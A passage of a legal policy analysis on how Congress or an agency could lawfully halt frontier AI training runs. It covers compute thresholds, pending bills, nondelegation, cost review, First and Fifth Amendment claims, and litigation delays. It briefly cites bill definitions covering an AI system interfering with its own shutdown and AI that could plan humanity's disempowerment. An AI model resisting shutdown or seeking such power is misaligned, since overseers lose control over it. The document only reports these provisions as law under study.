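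Findings about cost would help show that Congress had made the tradeoff. The law could begin: "Congress finds that this prohibition may stop frontier training for several years, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year, and accepts that cost." Findings don't grant a power, so they would not save a law whose operative clauses never mention stopping. But in a general-safety law, Barrett might treat them as a clue that Congress had expected a halt.

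An end date would make the law more acceptable to judges and possibly to legislators. If the power expired after three years, Congress would not have to vote to end it, so the President could not keep it by vetoing a repeal, as Gorsuch fears. But the halt would end on schedule even if nobody had learned to prove safety, and its supporters would have to get it through Congress again. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would end its testing program after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

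### Who may change the threshold

A halt on training has to use a threshold that officials can check in advance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a model's capabilities usually can't be measured until after training, while a developer can estimate the computation for a run before it starts. But a fixed computing threshold weakens as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take only about 1.25 × 10^26 in three years, and a halt at 10^27 would no longer stop it.

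The United States had this problem in the 1990s, when export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself later became obsolete, and according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

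Letting an agency update the threshold can bring the major questions doctrine back into a law that had otherwise avoided it. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a statute that requires licenses for frontier models and tells the Commerce Department to update the technical definition of those models. For ten years the department uses a computing threshold. Then a new type of AI becomes powerful with little computation, and the department switches to a test based on capabilities. The institute suggests that a court with deregulatory leanings might not find the general instruction clear enough to authorize this expansion. That concern seems realistic, and it would be greater if nobody could get a license, because every change to the definition would then extend a halt.

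Under the pending FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the computing threshold, so it could exempt models but never extend the law to smaller training runs. This is very safe in court but of little use against efficient training that falls below the threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, also pending, would let the Energy Department propose any new definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That also removes the major question, since Congress itself would adopt the change, but it could take years.

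The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill about shutting down AI systems, goes to the other extreme by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the bill's main definitions every year. The department would have to consider national security, the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and any other factor it thinks relevant. This might work in a law that mainly requires companies to build an off switch. But if the law halted training, the department could extend the halt to much of the software industry by changing the definitions, and a court would probably want clearer permission from Congress.

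As a compromise, the statute could let the agency lower the threshold for a stated reason, but not below a stated floor. One clause might read: "The Agency may by rule lower the threshold, to no less than 10^25 operations, to cover training runs likely to match a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2026." The comparison with a past year comes from a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The institute's paper notes that such a comparison could cause lawsuits unless the statute expressly let an agency calculate the number for each year. The floor matters more than the comparison for the major questions doctrine, because it shows the judge the largest halt that Congress accepted.

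Congress might also want to speed up the rulemaking, which normally takes between several months and several years. It can set a deadline or shorten the public comment period. It should also expressly delegate to the agency the power to define a training run. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department and upheld the definition. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency can no longer count on that deference.

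### What the pending bills would allow

None of the bills now before Congress contains the express-halt clause, although some would let the federal government stop certain kinds of AI work.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no safety standard that a system must pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it failed every test.

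An agency could not lawfully halt training under this bill. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress data for its own decisions, and the department would have to recommend a plan for federal oversight within 360 days. The plan must cover licensing, and the program must also develop options that include "potential nationalization". A developer would argue persuasively that Congress had not yet authorized an agency to refuse every license if it was still waiting for advice about licensing. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing for a vote on the 2025 text in September 2026.

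The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to giving an agency a power to halt training. Most of the bill concerns published safety frameworks, audits and independent assessments, but section 8 creates an emergency power that works in several steps:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a developer's work on a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.
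2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The developer may ask for a hearing within 10 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary may then make a full finding and issue a final order for 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.

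A Secretary with good evidence could lawfully use this power to stop one developer's training run. The major questions doctrine would probably make little difference in that case, because the bill names "development" and "suspending". But the bill would not authorize the training standard. Section 8 requires a finding about a particular model and puts the burden on the government, whereas the standard covers every developer at once and treats doubt as a reason to refuse.

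A Secretary might try to reach the same result by sending an order to every frontier developer and renewing it each quarter. The bill's definitions give this some support, because "imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary who thought every new frontier model carried a small but material chance of mass death could say so in each order. Courts would probably reject this. The short time limits, the developer's right to a hearing and the heading "emergency orders" all suggest a targeted power, and a series of identical orders would look like the kind of slicing Hemel describes.

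The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to halt training by other routes. Section 8 would be the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could act with the "purpose or effect" of limiting frontier development because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Judges would therefore have to consider what a government action did as well as how it was worded. An agency relying on the Defense Production Act might argue that it acted because of a lack of proof, not an imminent risk. That argument could get it past the exclusivity clause, but the agency would still have to find a power to halt training in the Defense Production Act, and the newer, narrower act would count against it, much as the tobacco laws counted against the FDA.

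An agency might rely instead on the bill's section on safety frameworks, which directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for them. The agency could try to make each framework include a promise not to train until the developer has proved safety. But the listed contents of a framework cover decisions to deploy a model or use it internally and don't include decisions to train one. The agency would be making the general-safety argument again, with text that supports it less well.

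The FRONTIER Act came from a larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The larger proposal's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released it as a discussion draft in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text with titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, including transparency duties for frontier models. An agency could not use these duties to halt training, because a developer could disclose everything and continue. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

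One of two proposals that would require an off switch is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take proportionate action, such as cutting off users or shutting a system down, after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths. The list of actions is not exclusive, so an agency might argue that pausing work on the system's successor was also proportionate. That argument would be hard to win in court, because a model that has not been trained cannot have been involved in an incident.

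According to Stanciuc's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026), Senator John Kennedy's proposal would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. As described there, the proposal offers no basis for a halt either, because a developer could comply by adding the mechanism to each new model.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to its summary, the Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what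 the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

Congress itself would impose both the permanent ban and the pause, so a court would have no major question to decide about either. The pause is unusual because the agency's rules would end the halt rather than begin it, so an agency that was slow to write them would prolong the pause without claiming any power. The outcome would be less certain once the agency issued its first rules. If those rules were the standard that halts training, a developer could argue that Congress meant the pause to be temporary and the rules to let development resume. The agency would reply that a Congress willing to stop all advanced development would hardly be surprised that its regulator did the same. That is a stronger argument than any agency would have under a general safety law alone.

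The definition of superintelligence could also cause trouble because it includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. A developer and the agency could disagree sharply about whether the next model qualifies. The agency would have clear authority to ban superintelligence, but it might need to prove that a particular training run would produce it. A computing threshold would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

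### Status and prospects

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also assigned to the Science Committee. The latest House plan is still an outline, so it has no clause for a court to interpret (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Could an agency halt training under it? | Latest known stage |
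|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | No, it restricts only deployment | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Sanders data center bill | No, it stops only construction | Referred to a Senate committee, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Probably not | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, for a particular model and after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees |
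| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Almost certainly not | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress would impose the halt, and the agency would enforce it | Announced, September 2026 |
| Kennedy proposal | No, as described | Planned for introduction, September 2026 |
| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer plan | Depends on the text | Outline, November 2026 |

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will die then. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they will have to start over in committee. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. According to Stanciuc, members of both parties told the Associated Press in September that they expected no AI legislation to advance. Senator Mark Warner said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

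In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute post, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress have shown more appetite for strict regulation. But Londono, who favors light regulation, points out that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that also favors light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Solender reported that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September. An express halt therefore has very little chance while Trump is in office unless opinion changes sharply.

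A narrow emergency power is more likely to pass. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft that would let the government act against advanced models only when they pose imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Such a law would give the government its first clear power to stop a dangerous training run.

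A disaster could change the politics quickly, and Solender notes that crises have produced most of the recent cooperation between the parties. Legislators writing a law in a few weeks would probably choose broad words, because those are easiest to agree on. If they wanted the law to cover a halt, they would need to include it explicitly.

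## What challenges remain after Congress has spoken clearly

If Congress enacted the express-halt clause, developers would lose their best argument but would still sue. They could argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, that the agency had reasoned badly, or that the halt violated their rights to speech and property. These arguments are fairly weak against a carefully drafted law, but a judge could still suspend the halt for years while the courts decide whether it is lawful.

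### Whether Congress can delegate the halt

The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power. Congress may let an agency use judgment in carrying out a law, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

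One of those statutes authorized the President to prohibit interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil pumped beyond what a state allowed. Congress passed it during the Depression, after oil prices had collapsed and some Texas producers had exceeded the state's limits. President Roosevelt imposed the ban within a month. Violators faced a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison.

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court looked for a policy on hot oil, a standard for the President's decision, and a finding he had to make before acting. It found none of them. Roosevelt could impose the prohibition or not, "as he may see fit". The act's general list of purposes didn't help, because it favored the fullest use of industrial capacity but also allowed temporary limits on production. The government argued that a required finding would be a formality, because any President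 would act in the public interest. The Court answered that good motives are no substitute for constitutional authority. Only one justice dissented.

The express-halt clause has everything the hot oil law lacked. Its policy is that nobody may begin a covered run without proof of safety, and its standard is proof beyond substantial doubt. The agency must make a finding before it lets a run go ahead, and the word "shall" requires it to prohibit the rest. An older precedent also supports the clause. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld an 1810 law that made the return of certain trade restrictions depend on whether Britain or France had stopped interfering with neutral American shipping.

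Developers would rely on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), although the government won that case. Six justices upheld a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charge telecommunications companies whatever is "sufficient" to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. But the Supreme Court repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will "affect the entire national economy" than when it settles a narrow technical question, such as what counts as a country grain elevator. A halt to frontier training would affect every industry that expected to use the next models.

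The major questions doctrine encourages Congress to state a large power openly, but the nondelegation doctrine then requires limits in proportion to the power's size. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* had eased many of the concerns about broad delegations, since courts now read such laws more strictly. Strict reading helps little when the law is explicit, because a judge cannot avoid the constitutional problem by deciding that Congress never granted the power.

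The problem is worst if Congress merely permits a halt. Such a law would resemble the hot oil law, because the agency could impose the halt or not. The agency couldn't fix this by promising to be careful. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by adopting limits of its own. Congress has to write them:

- A definition of "safe" and a standard of proof let a court check whether the agency followed the law. The FCC's law passed partly because "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum.
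- A floor under the computing threshold fixes the widest halt the agency can impose. The agency could still adapt to new technology above that floor, as the FCC may do when it updates the list of subsidized services.
- If the halt is optional, Congress should say when the agency may choose it. For example, the agency might first have to find that no milder standard would keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a million.
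- An end date returns the decision to Congress. An act of 1794 let the President impose a shipping embargo only while Congress was out of session, and any embargo had to end within 15 days of the next session's start.

With these limits, the express-halt version would very probably survive. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in the FCC case and would be the hardest to persuade. Gorsuch accepted in an earlier dissent that Congress may make a rule depend on a fact that the executive finds, such as whether France has stopped seizing ships. But deciding whether a developer has "proved" safety takes more judgment, so he might still object.

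Kavanaugh also suggested a stricter test for independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. That concern has mostly gone away because in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the legal protections for agency independence, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. An AI agency would therefore probably answer to the President, which would make the delegation easier to defend. But a President who disliked the halt could appoint an agency head who was easily convinced that models were safe.

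### The agency's reasons and the cost of a halt

Challengers could also argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. If the statute expressly requires the halt, this claim would be harder to make than against an ordinary rule, since a court can hardly call an agency arbitrary for doing what Congress ordered. But the agency would still have to explain its own decisions, such as where one training run ends and another begins, or why a developer's safety case leaves substantial doubt.

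The leading precedent is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, mainly because it had come to doubt that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI agency would make a similar mistake if it rejected a safety case without discussing the developer's main evidence. Winning on this point wouldn't let the developer start training, though, because the court would normally return the application to the agency for a better explanation.

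Courts defer more to agencies when the science is unsettled. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The regulators' assumption favored the industry, but the same deference would help an agency that thought nobody could yet predict what a new model would do.

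Whether the agency must also weigh the cost of the halt depends on the statute, as two Clean Air Act cases show. In *Whitman*, the Court unanimously held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, which must be at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the EPA could regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA thought it could ignore cost when making that finding, but five justices disagreed because "appropriate" naturally includes cost. The EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could quantify from reducing those toxic pollutants were only $4 million to $6 million a year.

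The express-halt clause is much closer to *Whitman*. It makes proof of safety the only condition for a training run and permits a halt to all covered training. A developer that objected to the cost would be objecting to Congress's choice. If the halt is optional, the agency makes that choice, and after *Michigan* it should assume it must consider cost.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit set aside most of a ban on nearly all asbestos products because the EPA had not adequately justified it. The EPA had spent about ten years preparing the ban under a law that required it to control unreasonable risks with the "least burdensome" adequate measure. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The court objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly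 examining measures in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It also criticized the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitutes and relying too much on unquantified benefits.

An AI agency with an optional halt could make all of these mistakes. It would need to explain why testing, security rules or a higher threshold would not be enough, address whether developers would move their training abroad, and estimate the halt's benefit. If the halt cost $50 billion a year and the agency valued each life saved at $10 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use, the halt would have to prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year to break even. Eliminating a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people would be enough, but the agency would have to defend the 0.5% estimate, and critics could produce experts who thought it was a thousand times too high.

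The court decided the asbestos case under a more demanding test than most agency rules face, because the statute required "substantial evidence" as well as the least burdensome measure. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported. A drafter who wants an agency to be able to halt training should leave such phrases out of the law.

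### Speech and property

A developer could also claim that training is protected speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They rely on the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, in which a federal judge ruled that a cryptographer's encryption software was speech and that he should not need a government license to publish it. They doubt that a model's weights are protected, because weights instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. The government's best reply is that the halt restricts neither kind of expression, since developers could keep writing and publishing training code but could not run it above the threshold. Courts have allowed rules aimed at what code does. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked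 DVDs.

The speech claim would endanger the standard if a judge treated the training run itself as speech. Even then, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing process with procedural safeguards. That seems too optimistic for this standard. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a quick court decision. The express halt puts the burden on the developer and could last for years. But judges would probably review it less strictly than film censorship, since the government would be trying to prevent physical harm rather than suppress a message. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that could shut down an app with 170 million American users, because Congress had a good reason unrelated to what those users said.

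The property claim would rest on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer would argue that it had built data centers for training runs it could no longer begin. The government would answer that a limit on one use of property is usually not a taking, and that the developer can still use the same chips to serve existing models. It could cite *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which a state ban on alcohol cut the value of a brewery from $10,000 to about $2,500 and the Supreme Court required no compensation. A developer with a building designed for one large run would have a better claim than most. If a developer won, the court would normally order compensation and leave the halt in place.

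The speech and property claims apply equally to a congressional ban, because the Constitution protects the same rights whether Congress or an agency imposes the restriction. The other two challenges largely disappear, because Congress delegates no major decision when it enacts a ban itself, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not require Congress to explain its decision, answer comments or compare costs with benefits.

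### Suspending the rule during the case

A developer that sues can ask for a stay, an order that suspends the rule while the case continues. The judge considers whether the developer will probably win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect others and the public. Both sides could claim irreparable harm from a wrong decision, the developer because it generally cannot recover lost profits from the government, and the agency because it cannot undo a catastrophe. The strength of the legal arguments would therefore matter a great deal, and they favor the agency when Congress has expressly authorized the halt.

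But the developer needs to persuade only one judge at first, and it usually has some choice of where to sue. Judges sometimes suspend rules shortly before they take effect. Law360's *Md. Judge Stays Reforms Set To Shrink ACA Coverage Pool* describes how a federal judge in Maryland did this to a set of health insurance rules after finding that the challengers would probably win.

In the best-known stay of a federal rule, five Supreme Court justices suspended the Clean Power Plan on February 9, 2016, without giving reasons. The D.C. Circuit had refused a stay less than three weeks earlier and had not yet heard the case. The Supreme Court had apparently never before suspended a federal regulation at such an early stage.

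The challengers to the Clean Power Plan had learned from *Michigan v. EPA*, where the mercury rule stayed in force during the litigation and most power plants had already complied or begun to comply by the time the EPA lost. This time, the temporary order suspended the rule during the litigation. The D.C. Circuit heard nearly seven hours of argument in September 2016 but had still not ruled when a new administration repealed the plan, so the temporary order in practice decided the matter.

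### How far a court's order reaches

Until recently, a judge who thought a federal policy unlawful could bar the government from applying it to anyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), six justices held that judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may now be no broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

The decision left another remedy open. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges have long read this as letting them vacate a rule, which cancels it for everyone. Lubbers notes in *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?* that courts have done this for decades, especially since a 1967 case made it easier to challenge a rule before the government enforced it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves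 Focus to Administrative Law*, vacating a rule has the same practical effect as the injunctions that *CASA* restricted. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* reports that at least one court has since held that *CASA* does not limit this power, even when a judge uses it before the final ruling.

Vacatur has serious critics. *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act*, a University of Virginia law school paper, argues that "set aside" only requires a judge to disregard an unlawful rule when deciding the case at hand. In September 2026, Judge Kathryn Mizelle of Florida went further and concluded that vacatur would probably be unconstitutional even if Congress clearly authorized it. In *District Court Declares Vacatur (Likely) Unconstitutional*, Blackman (2026) expects Gorsuch to welcome that view and Roberts and Kavanaugh to reject it.

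The Supreme Court may soon decide whether courts can vacate rules universally. The government asked it to do so in October 2026, according to Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). The site's statistical model put the chance that the Court would take the case at 76%.

Whether a court protects everyone affected by a rule or only the plaintiffs matters less for the training standard than for most rules. It matters a great deal for a rule on health insurance, which affects millions of people who will never sue. But only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them can afford lawyers. If one developer won an order that protected only itself, its competitors would quickly ask for the same. Until they got it, the halt would apply to every developer except the first to sue, which would be unfair and not very safe.

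### How five years could pass

The Texas Medical Association's case shows how long such a challenge can take. The association challenged rules on payments between doctors and insurers on November 30, 2022 (Mejdrich, 2026, *Full 5th Circ. Invalidates Part Of No Surprises Act Rules*). A district judge vacated parts of the rules in August 2023. An appeals panel sided with the government in October 2024, and the full Fifth Circuit reversed the panel on August 11, 2026, according to the association's law firm (Sidley, 2026). The full court upheld the vacatur of two provisions and reversed it for a third (Mealey's, 2026, *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies’ No Surprises Act Rule*). Two months later the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

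The following timeline applies the same intervals to the training standard and adds an early stay. It assumes the standard is lawful and the agency eventually wins.

| Months after the lawsuit | What happens | May developers train? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency publishes the rule, and developers sue and ask for a stay | Yes, the rule takes effect in 60 days |
| 1 | A district judge stays the rule | Yes |
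| 4 | The appeals court and the Supreme Court decline to lift the stay | Yes |
| 9 | The district judge rules for the developers and vacates the rule | Yes |
| 23 | An appeals panel rules for the agency, and the developers ask the full court to rehear the case | Yes, while the request is pending |
| 30 | The full court agrees, which cancels the panel's decision | Yes |
| 44 | The full court rules for the developers | Yes |
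| 46 | The government asks the Supreme Court to take the case | Yes |
| About 60 | The Supreme Court upholds the rule | No |

The agency would win after five years, but it would have stopped nothing in the meantime. Its threshold might also be out of date by then, because more efficient training could produce equally capable models below it. At least one presidential election would have taken place, and a new administration might stop defending the rule.

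A case can move much faster when the justices want it to. In the tariff litigation, the Supreme Court expedited the schedule and took one of the cases before the appeals court ruled. It heard argument on November 5, 2025, and decided on February 20, 2026, about ten months after the challengers sued. The government kept collecting the tariffs throughout. If judges likewise left the training standard in effect during litigation, the delay would instead hurt developers, who could lose a year of training to a rule that a court later struck down.

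Congress can shorten the process. The TikTok law sent every challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the law passed. Congress could also try to forbid stays, as it did for wartime price controls in 1942. The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), though a court might be less willing to uphold one in peacetime.

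Congress could more simply put the prohibition in the statute and leave only the approvals to the agency, as it does with new drugs. The model clause tells the agency to prohibit training, so a stay of the agency's rule would leave no prohibition in force. If the statute said "No person shall begin a covered training run until the Agency finds that the developer has proved the model safe", suspending the agency's rules would not let anyone start. A developer would need an injunction against enforcement of the statute, and after *CASA* that injunction would ordinarily protect only the companies that had sued.
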